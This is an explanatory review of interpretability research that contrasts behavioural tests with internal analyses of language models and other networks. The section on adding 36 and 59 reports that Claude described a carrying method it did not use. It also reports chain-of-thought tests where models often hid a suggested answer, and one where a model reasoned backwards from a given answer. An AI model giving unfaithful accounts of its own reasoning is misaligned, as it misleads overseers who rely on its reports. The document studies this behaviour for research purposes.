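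The last column gives more support to the division. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and when Hanna and colleagues sorted the tasks by which circuits could do them, the five formal tasks formed a separate group. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole heads and feed-forward blocks, or with single neurons, instead of connections. They argue that testing circuits on other tasks is a better measure than overlap because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most.

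Even so, a circuit for one formal task typically produced only about a tenth of the performance on another. This is some evidence that formal tasks share mechanisms, but it falls far short of showing a single network like the one Mahowald and colleagues describe in people. The comparison with the brain is also uneven, because scans show activity in areas containing millions of cells. Two tasks could use different cells in the same area, and a scan would show overlap where a circuit analysis would not.

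### Self-repair

Removing a part may do little harm because other parts change what they contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. When researchers knocked out one attention layer while the model was recalling facts, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer. This *self-repair* occurred even though Chinchilla's developers had not used dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't depend too much on any of them.

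In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using general text instead of one narrow task. The rest of the model usually compensated for only part of the loss, though it sometimes overcompensated, and the amount varied greatly between prompts. Some of this self-repair came from rescaling. Before producing an answer, a transformer divides its running total by a measure of that total's size. If removing a head shrinks that measure from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter, although no other part has taken over the head's job.

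Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally oppose a head's effect and do so less when the head is gone. Ahmad and colleagues think this kind of opposition mainly explains self-repair. They gradually changed the signal of one or two important neurons from its normal value, through neutral, to its opposite. A true backup should stay at its usual level until the signal is weak enough, then switch on. Instead, the contributions of the later units they tested tended to change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 such units, 52 were *counterweights*, which opposed the signal, and 16 reinforced it.

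Suppose that a neuron adds 10 points to the score for the right answer, and another component responds to the neuron's signal by subtracting 4. Disabling the neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6. A researcher who expected a fall of 10 might wrongly conclude that a backup had started and supplied the other 4 points.

Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly true-or-false judgements, measured at a single token, so other tasks may involve real backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as expected if they balance the removed heads, while a set of backup heads contributed more. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this increase, so the backup heads were not just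 reacting to the loss of that direct input.

An intact model may use a part even if ablating it causes only a small loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports an experiment that removed the five heads in each model that most clearly attended to whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This reduced the ability to continue repeated sequences by only 3.6% in GPT-2 Large, and by no more than 63.7% in any model. The five heads may well do this job in the intact model, but other heads can do most of it without them. Similarly, ants can measure distance without optic flow but still use it when it is available.

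Researchers can reduce this problem by removing groups of parts together, or by testing whether a circuit is sufficient. Hanna's method tests sufficiency, but it still ranks connections one at a time. If two heads can do the same job, each may get a low rank, or the circuits for two tasks may each include a different one. Some of the low overlap between the tasks' circuits could therefore come from duplicate parts.

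### Artificial aphasias

Neurologists distinguish several types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand speech fairly well, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In 2026, three groups of researchers damaged language models and compared the results with these disorders.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two related models. OLMo is an ordinary transformer. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer routes each token through eight of its 64 feed-forward blocks, called experts. The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with each type of aphasia and ranked the units by how much they contributed to that training. They then damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of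 units in the original models by setting their outputs to zero or giving them random weights.

Wang and colleagues scored the models on a text version of a clinical test on which anything below 93.8 out of 100 counts as aphasia. The undamaged models scored about 94 or 95. Damaging the selected units lowered the score more than damaging an equal number of random ones. In OLMo, damage to the "Broca" and "Wernicke" units led to similar scores, while in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the "Wernicke" damage was more harmful. The researchers concluded that language functions are more separate in mixture-of-experts models.

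A single overall score is poor evidence that the two sets of experts have separate functions, because one set may matter more than the other. Showing separate functions would require a double dissociation between grammar and meaning. Some of the sample answers fit this pattern, but they are only a few examples. The random lesions are also a weak control, because units that contribute a lot to training on patients' speech may contribute a lot to processing any text. Units chosen in the same way from healthy people's speech would have been a better comparison.

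Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about a billion weights each, without trying to produce a particular type of aphasia. They targeted seven kinds of weight matrix, four in the attention heads and three in the feed-forward blocks. In one layer at a time, they set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a matrix's weights to zero. An AI model checked 112,426 of the resulting answers for 21 symptoms, along with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without aphasia.

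| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

A difference in severity can't explain this pattern, because people had more of some symptoms and the models had more of others. Part of the looping occurred because Roll and colleagues always took the most probable token. But the models also lacked the combinations of symptoms that define the classic types of aphasia. In a smaller sample that speech therapists had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted one of those types and none of the 255 model texts did.

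Damage to feed-forward weights more often made answers vague, formulaic or off-topic, while damage to attention weights more often caused problems with fluency and the form of words. The two patterns were similar overall, but the difference appeared in all five models and remained when the researchers replaced weights with their average instead of zero. Damage to early layers caused most of the problems with grammar and meaning, while damage to the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. In models with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

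*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that would produce one of three targets: aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. Its researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and the scrambled text that damaged models often write. They then asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a sandwich. For each model, task and target, they switched off attention heads until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, and then restored every head they could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. With 101 heads disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat began its Cinderella story "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

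The researchers concluded that they had isolated separate but heavily entangled circuits for different language functions. The evidence for entanglement is much stronger. The Broca and Wernicke lesions of the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. The damaged models' answers to new prompts were still impaired, but only 1 of 184 showed the type of aphasia that the lesion was supposed to cause. The search had found sets of heads whose loss made one answer look like Broca's aphasia without giving the model a Broca-like disorder. With so many combinations of heads to choose from, it is not surprising that some satisfied the classifier.

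All three studies found that damage to different parts of a model can impair language in different ways. Their conclusions differ on whether these impairments resemble human aphasia, partly because they measured resemblance differently. Wang and colleagues relied on an overall score and a few examples, Roll and colleagues compared complete sets of symptoms, and the third group selected lesions for their resemblance to aphasia. That resemblance did not hold on new prompts, which supports Roll and colleagues' more sceptical view. However, only Wang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, so their claim about experts needs a better test.

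### A missing stage in place of a lesion

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used a different design, which relied on a deficit the model already had. According to a leading theory, people name a picture in two stages. They first select a word by its meaning and then put its sounds together. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, produces written tokens and has no stage for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that a disrupted LLaVA would make meaning-related errors on the same pictures as people with aphasia, but not sound-related ones.

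One study added random noise to the weights of the vision-language model LLaVA, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million answers to the pictures in a standard naming test. For each type of response, the study then calculated whether the pictures that often produced that response in LLaVA also often produced it in 88 patients.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation over 175 pictures |
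|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | Match | 0.44 |
| Related in meaning and sound ("rat") | Match | 0.41 |
| Related in meaning ("dog") | Match | 0.32 |
| No answer | Uncertain | 0.42 |
| Nonword that sounds similar | Uncertain | 0.35 |
| Real word that sounds similar ("mat") | No match | 0.11 |
| Nonword that sounds different | No match | 0.08 |

Yang and colleagues took this as independent evidence that people name pictures in two separable stages. All six of their definite predictions were correct. Yang and colleagues also describe the result as confirming a prediction that six types of error would match and two would not, but they had made no definite prediction for two of those eight types. One of these two, the similar-sounding nonword, is a problem for their account. According to the theory, such errors arise while a person is assembling sounds, yet they matched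 in a model that doesn't assemble sounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures whose names are hard to select also produce more nonwords, which may be true, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

General difficulty could explain many of the other matches too. Pictures that are hard for everyone tend to produce more errors of several types in both patients and models, even if the errors have different causes. LLaVA's most common error was never the same as the patients', except on pictures where both mostly gave no answer. Yang and colleagues could test whether difficulty explains the matches by comparing pictures of equal difficulty.

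The averages also make the mismatches look clearer than they are. For similar-sounding real words, the correlation reached 0.27 with noise in layer 19. This may partly reflect choosing the best of 40 layers, but it is as high as the best correlation for correct answers in four smaller models, which Yang and colleagues count as a success. They did not compare error types in those models, so the whole pattern comes from one model.

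Even a perfect pattern would show only that the patients' sound-related errors depend on something LLaVA lacks, possibly knowledge of how words sound. It would not establish two stages, because a person who chose words by meaning and sound together, in a single stage, would also have that knowledge and differ from LLaVA. Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech to see whether the missing matches appear. That would be a good test of whether sound matters, but a single-stage theory would predict the same result.

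*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, shows how easily errors can mislead. The researchers used a formula to predict the location of patients' brain damage from their errors, then applied it to the errors of a disrupted LLaVA. They compared each predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's. The lesions matched better than chance in 67% of the naming conditions. When most of LLaVA's errors were sound-related, the formula predicted damage to the brain pathway associated with such errors in people, although LLaVA has no stage for assembling sounds.

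Fridriksson and colleagues state that such a match does not imply the same mechanism. The test may not need a language model, because an invented set of errors resembling those of some patients would probably produce a similar match.

### Advantages over evidence from patients

Researchers who damage a network know exactly which weights they changed and how well the network performed beforehand. They don't have to worry that it relearned the task in the months between injury and testing. They can also report every lesion, as Roll and colleagues did with 2,528, so readers see more than the extreme cases. Researchers lose this last advantage if they search for lesions with the desired effect and keep only those.

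Individual differences exist in models too, where they are easier to measure. In Roll and colleagues' experiments, models that had been further trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms after damage than versions without that training, although the pattern of symptoms was similar. A network's history can therefore change how severe a lesion appears, just as practice before an injury can in a person.

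Even when the damage is exact, a harder task can fail before an easier one. Researchers can check for this by increasing the damage in small steps and comparing lesions that cause equal losses on one task. Self-repair is harder to avoid. A neurologist can limit it by testing a patient early, since the patient may take months to find another way to do something. But in a language model, the remaining parts respond to the ablation during the same run in which the researcher measures its effect.

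## Comparing behavioural verdicts with what is found inside networks

An ablation can show that part of a network matters to a task without showing what procedure that part belongs to. Researchers have tried to work out the whole procedure for a few simple tasks. They can then compare it with what the network's behaviour suggested.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *modular addition*, the count starts again whenever it reaches a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that small transformers trained on modular addition turn it into rotation around a circle.

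Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain *grokking*, in which a network soon gets its training examples right but fails on new ones for a long time, then fairly suddenly starts to succeed. They found that the mechanism for rotation had grown gradually inside the network before this jump, and that the network later lost the parts that had memorised the training sums. Someone who tested the network only on new sums would have concluded that it had learned nothing general until the jump.

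Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks of a slightly different design also get every sum right but add by another method. Both methods place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart on a 12-hour clock face. The *Clock* method adds the angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

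The *Pizza* method finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For every pair that adds up to 1, this midpoint lies on the line through the centre from 15 to 195 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line nearest the midpoint.

| Pair adding up to 1 | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre (edge = 1) |
|---|---|---|
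| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 3 and 10 | 15° | 0.26 |

The method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but some pairs were nearly opposite. Their networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

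"The Clock and the Pizza" compares a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed, so that it could not learn to multiply its two input numbers together. The Clock method requires multiplication, but the Pizza method requires only absolute values, which a network's ordinary units can easily compute.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
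| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the distance between the two numbers affects the score a network gives the right answer before choosing an answer. It is 0 if the score depends only on distance and 1 if distance has no effect. The Pizza method should give the right answer a higher score for pairs like 6 and 7 than for pairs like 3 and 10. *Gradient symmetry* compares the effects of slightly changing the network's representation of each number. If only the midpoint matters, changing either representation has the same effect.

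Zhong and colleagues also made the network with fixed attention rely on a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely on pairs certain distances apart, as the Pizza method predicts. A formula for the Pizza method then explained 99% of the variation in its scores, while one for the Clock method explained 75%.

The networks' answers were all correct, so they could not have revealed any difference between the networks. But an outsider who could see the scores could have measured distance irrelevance without looking inside. The scores are a behavioural signature, as response times are for people.

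### One procedure or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues think that each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer, roughly, to a group of numbers, and that the network outputs the number that best fits all the circles. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are different ways of using one circle to narrow the answer.

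In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the networks differ even in this respect. They trained hundreds of networks and downloaded two that Zhong's group had published. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the units after attention formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

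Their own measurements only partly support this. They calculated how far apart different designs were on each of Zhong's measures. On distance irrelevance, the networks with fixed and ordinary attention were 0.21 apart, compared with a maximum of 1.25 between any two designs. But on gradient symmetry they were 0.78 apart, compared with a maximum of 1.35. They also found a few units in the networks with ordinary attention that responded partly to the sum itself, as the Clock method would require.

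The two designs therefore seem to differ in degree, and Zhong and colleagues had themselves suggested that some networks combine the methods. Even researchers who can read every weight can disagree about whether this is one procedure or two, because the answer depends on how much detail a description of a procedure should include. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends this research to multiplication, cites both views. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that a single label for a mechanism can also hide several interacting ones.

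### A circle that the model does not use for adding

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converting 14 into February. It does not move around a circle of months to get the answer, although it represents the months in one.

They showed this by activation patching. When they inserted activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, these insertions produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. Inserting activations from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February". The model combined the two inputs in layer 18, but the circle of months did not reliably appear at that position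 in the text until layers 22 to 25.

The model correctly answered 82% of the month questions involving up to 12 months, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. A model that moved around a circle would have no special difficulty there, because December and January are next to each other like any other consecutive months. The errors were already a hint that the model adds first and then converts the sum to a month, but they don't show which step failed.

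The insertions showed that the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month. When it gave a wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", its activations still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of insertions. A correct answer when asked separately to add 10 and 20 would not have shown that the model did this sum while answering the question about October.

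### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This description is partly right, because one path uses the fact that 6 and 9 sum to a number ending in 5. But it leaves out the estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find.

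The evidence for the two paths is also indirect. The method, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing*, traces steps through a *replacement model*, in which parts of the original model are replaced by components that are trained to imitate them and are easier to interpret. A path in the replacement model is therefore a hypothesis about the original, which researchers can test by changing the original's activations and checking the effect on its answers.

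Errors could provide a further test. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. The two-path method also gives 85 if its estimate is ten too low, but it gives 105 if the estimate is ten too high, and forgetting to carry would never produce 105. If a model often gave answers exactly ten too high, its behaviour would therefore fit the mechanism inside it better than the method it describes.

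Claude learned to explain addition from text written by people, who usually describe carrying digits. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the way it adds. A model's description of a standard method is therefore weak evidence that it used that method, because it would probably give the same description whichever method it used.

Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so it could not have helped to produce the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect what comes next, but may leave out something important. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another example, Claude was told that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and wrote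 out a calculation that led to 4. Internal evidence suggested that it had chosen an intermediate number by working backwards from the 4.

Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. A model's account of its reasoning is still a useful source of hypotheses, and the account of carrying yields clear predictions about errors. But researchers have to test such accounts like any other hypothesis.

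### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for a mechanism in a network by studying what it learned after its initial training. They first trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. Newton's laws would allow such predictions, but so would other methods, such as Johannes Kepler's, which described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity.

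Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that already used Newton's law would easily learn to do this. A program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program instead found complicated formulas that made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for its original task, not Newtonian mechanics.

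This test resembles the goggles test for chimpanzees, in which the animal has to apply what it has learned to a new situation. It is much better evidence than accurate predictions of orbits, because Newton's method and its rivals agree on those. But a network could fail the test for more than one reason. The further training might not have drawn on knowledge that the network had, just as GPT-4o could recite some invented facts but not combine them. The network also did not need to use forces to predict the orbits. A planet that orbits one star follows an ellipse, so a network that worked out the ellipse could predict the planet's path perfectly and still fail the test.

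In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned how general the failure was. Vafa's network received positions as discrete tokens. When Liu's group treated positions as continuous quantities and added noise during training, their transformers learned to fit ellipses. When the group also limited the networks to the most recent positions, the networks came to represent forces. Vafa's result is therefore good evidence about the networks Vafa's group trained, but not about what transformers can learn from orbits. Liu's networks also show more clearly than the Clock and the Pizza that networks can do the same task by different procedures.

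### Internal patterns without the supposed mechanism

Some experimental models carry out intermediate steps without writing them down. They feed an internal state, called a *latent thought*, back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would use a word. Researchers had found patterns in these states that looked like reasoning. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether the same patterns appeared in models that lacked the supposed mechanism.

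One of the patterns came from Coconut, a model trained to follow chains of linked statements. Its states seemed to hold several possible next steps at once and gradually give more weight to the correct one, as though it were searching all the branches of a tree in parallel. Another came from CODI, whose states seemed to store intermediate results during arithmetic.

Aswal and colleagues built versions of these models from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, along with several controls. The most important control, the *pause model*, was trained on the same schedule as Coconut but received fixed, learned tokens instead of its own fed-back states. It showed the search pattern as clearly as Coconut did. Another control kept the feedback but had a disrupted training schedule, and it showed the opposite pattern. The search pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than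 on the feedback that was supposed to explain it.

The scratchpad pattern was no more specific to CODI. The pause model's states matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did, and even a GPT-2 trained only to write out its reasoning showed some of the same pattern. In every model, the order of the states matched the order of the steps much less well as the problem went on, which is not what we would expect of a scratchpad.

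Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts, or the pause tokens, during the test.

| Model | Linked statements | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut followed linked statements equally well without the latent thoughts that had seemed to carry out a search. It did need its latent thoughts for arithmetic, where the search pattern was largely absent. The search pattern was therefore a poor guide to whether the model needed its latent thoughts.

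Redundancy complicates the first result, because Coconut might use its latent thoughts when they are available even if it does not need them. Aswal and colleagues tested this by amplifying the parts of each thought to which the answer was most sensitive. For linked statements, this changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model more often than amplifying random parts did. But the effect required strong amplification, so although the thoughts can change an answer, they may not normally do so.

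Removing the latent thoughts from the disrupted version of Coconut made it worse at following linked statements but better at arithmetic, which is a reason not to treat these models as one group. All of the models were small, with only six latent thoughts, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Separating written reasoning from extra computing

Ordinary language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning. The written steps might cause the improvement, or they might only accompany reasoning that happens in the activations. Writing more text also gives a model more computing time, which might help whatever the text contains. In some tasks, meaningless filler tokens provide much of the same benefit.

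Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, proposes separating these explanations with six conditions. One is an unaltered baseline, and the others are:

| What changes | Targeted change | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Change the content of a relevant step | Similar amount of text without that content |
| Internal states | Change activations that seem to carry an intermediate result | Sham change with the same computing cost |
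| Computing time | Add computing without targeting either | |

The control for written reasoning lets a researcher tell whether an improvement came from the content of the text or from its length. Without the sham change, a drop in accuracy might only show that disturbing the model makes it do worse. Wang also wants researchers to say in advance which results would count against their preferred explanation.

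Wang's own experiments compared methods of each kind on three models, with equal resources for each method. Methods that changed internal states did best on school-level arithmetic problems, by 1.9 percentage points. Written reasoning did best on questions that required information from several documents, by 2.3 points, and extra computing did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points. Wang concludes that researchers should study internal states by default, except for some kinds of task.

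The study's design is stronger than its evidence for this conclusion. In the document task, Wang made the written plan a necessary part of the process, so written reasoning could be expected to come out ahead. The margins are also small and depend on which methods were chosen to represent each explanation. More importantly, the method that improves a model most may not act on the mechanism the model normally uses.

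Wang's stronger evidence comes from the other experiments on arithmetic. Disabling the selected internal states lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham change did, and restoring them raised it by 6.3 points more. In a direct test of what the models depended on, they did better with corrupted written reasoning and intact states than with intact reasoning and disabled states. Aswal's controls show whether a particular training method is responsible for what researchers find inside a model.

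### A chip with no Donkey Kong transistor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, and recorded every transistor while the chip ran three video games. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

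Removing some transistors from the chip stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and removing others stopped only one of the other games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, which every program can use. A game fails if it needs an operation that depends on the missing transistor. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip has a separate part for each game, as the usual logic of double dissociation suggests.

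Jonas and Kording had more complete data than any neuroscientist has about a brain, so a shortage of data cannot explain the misleading result. The choice of behaviour was part of the problem, because three games are a poor set of tests for a chip whose parts add, compare and move numbers. They would have learned much more from the same lesions if they had tested those operations separately, but they would have needed some idea of what the chip does before they could choose such tests.

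### Several explanations of one network

Even a network small enough to examine completely may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual standards. More than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they started from possible procedures and searched the network for matches, several procedures fitted, and the same procedure could fit in different places.

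A network could compute the function "A or B, but not both" in at least two ways. It could compute "A or B" and then exclude the case where both are true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. Both procedures always give the same answer, so researchers have to examine the activations to determine which one they represent. If the same group of units can be matched to the steps of both procedures, the standard for a match is too weak to distinguish them.

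Moore proved that behaviour cannot distinguish equivalent machines, and Méloux and colleagues show that looking inside does not automatically remove the problem. Stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to predict the effects of many new interventions, could eliminate some of the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. An engineer may have no reason to choose between two explanations that both predict what a network will do and show how to change it, although someone who wants to know which procedure the network follows still has a reason to choose.

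Aswal and colleagues accept that this problem affects their own interventions, and say that an effect on behaviour is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a mechanism. In Feucht's experiments, the same explanation predicted the results of insertions in both directions and for months, weekdays and hours, so a rival explanation would have to predict all of these results too.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

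In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers who look inside language models for beliefs, desires or intentions often study too narrow a range of behaviour. For example, researchers have trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to tell whether a model is processing a true statement or a false one. Some early probes worked on ordinary statements but failed when the statements contained "not", so they had not found a general representation of truth.

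Even a probe that worked on every statement would not show that the model believes the statements it labels true. Philosophers distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose, as a lawyer preparing a defence may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. An experimenter therefore has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately to tell the two apart.

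Friedman and Duede support their argument with a well-known 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who thought their field had become too focused on neural circuits. One of the paper's examples is weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey affects only a small area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

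This is a strong argument for using behaviour to choose internal experiments, but it doesn't show that behaviour should have priority in general. Internal studies need not be limited to a narrow range of tests, because a researcher could vary the stakes while using a probe. Behaviour in many settings can also fail to rule out rival mechanisms, as the dispute about chimpanzees showed. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine the two kinds of evidence.

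Behavioural and internal evidence complement each other. Behaviour shows what a system can do, where it fails and which conditions make a difference, and any account of the internal parts has to explain these facts. Internal measurements can distinguish procedures that give the same answers, and can show that a model computed a step correctly even when its final answer was wrong. Interventions can then test whether the model uses what researchers have measured. In the study of months, the errors at the end of the year showed researchers where to look, and the insertions showed that the model had often already computed the correct sum.
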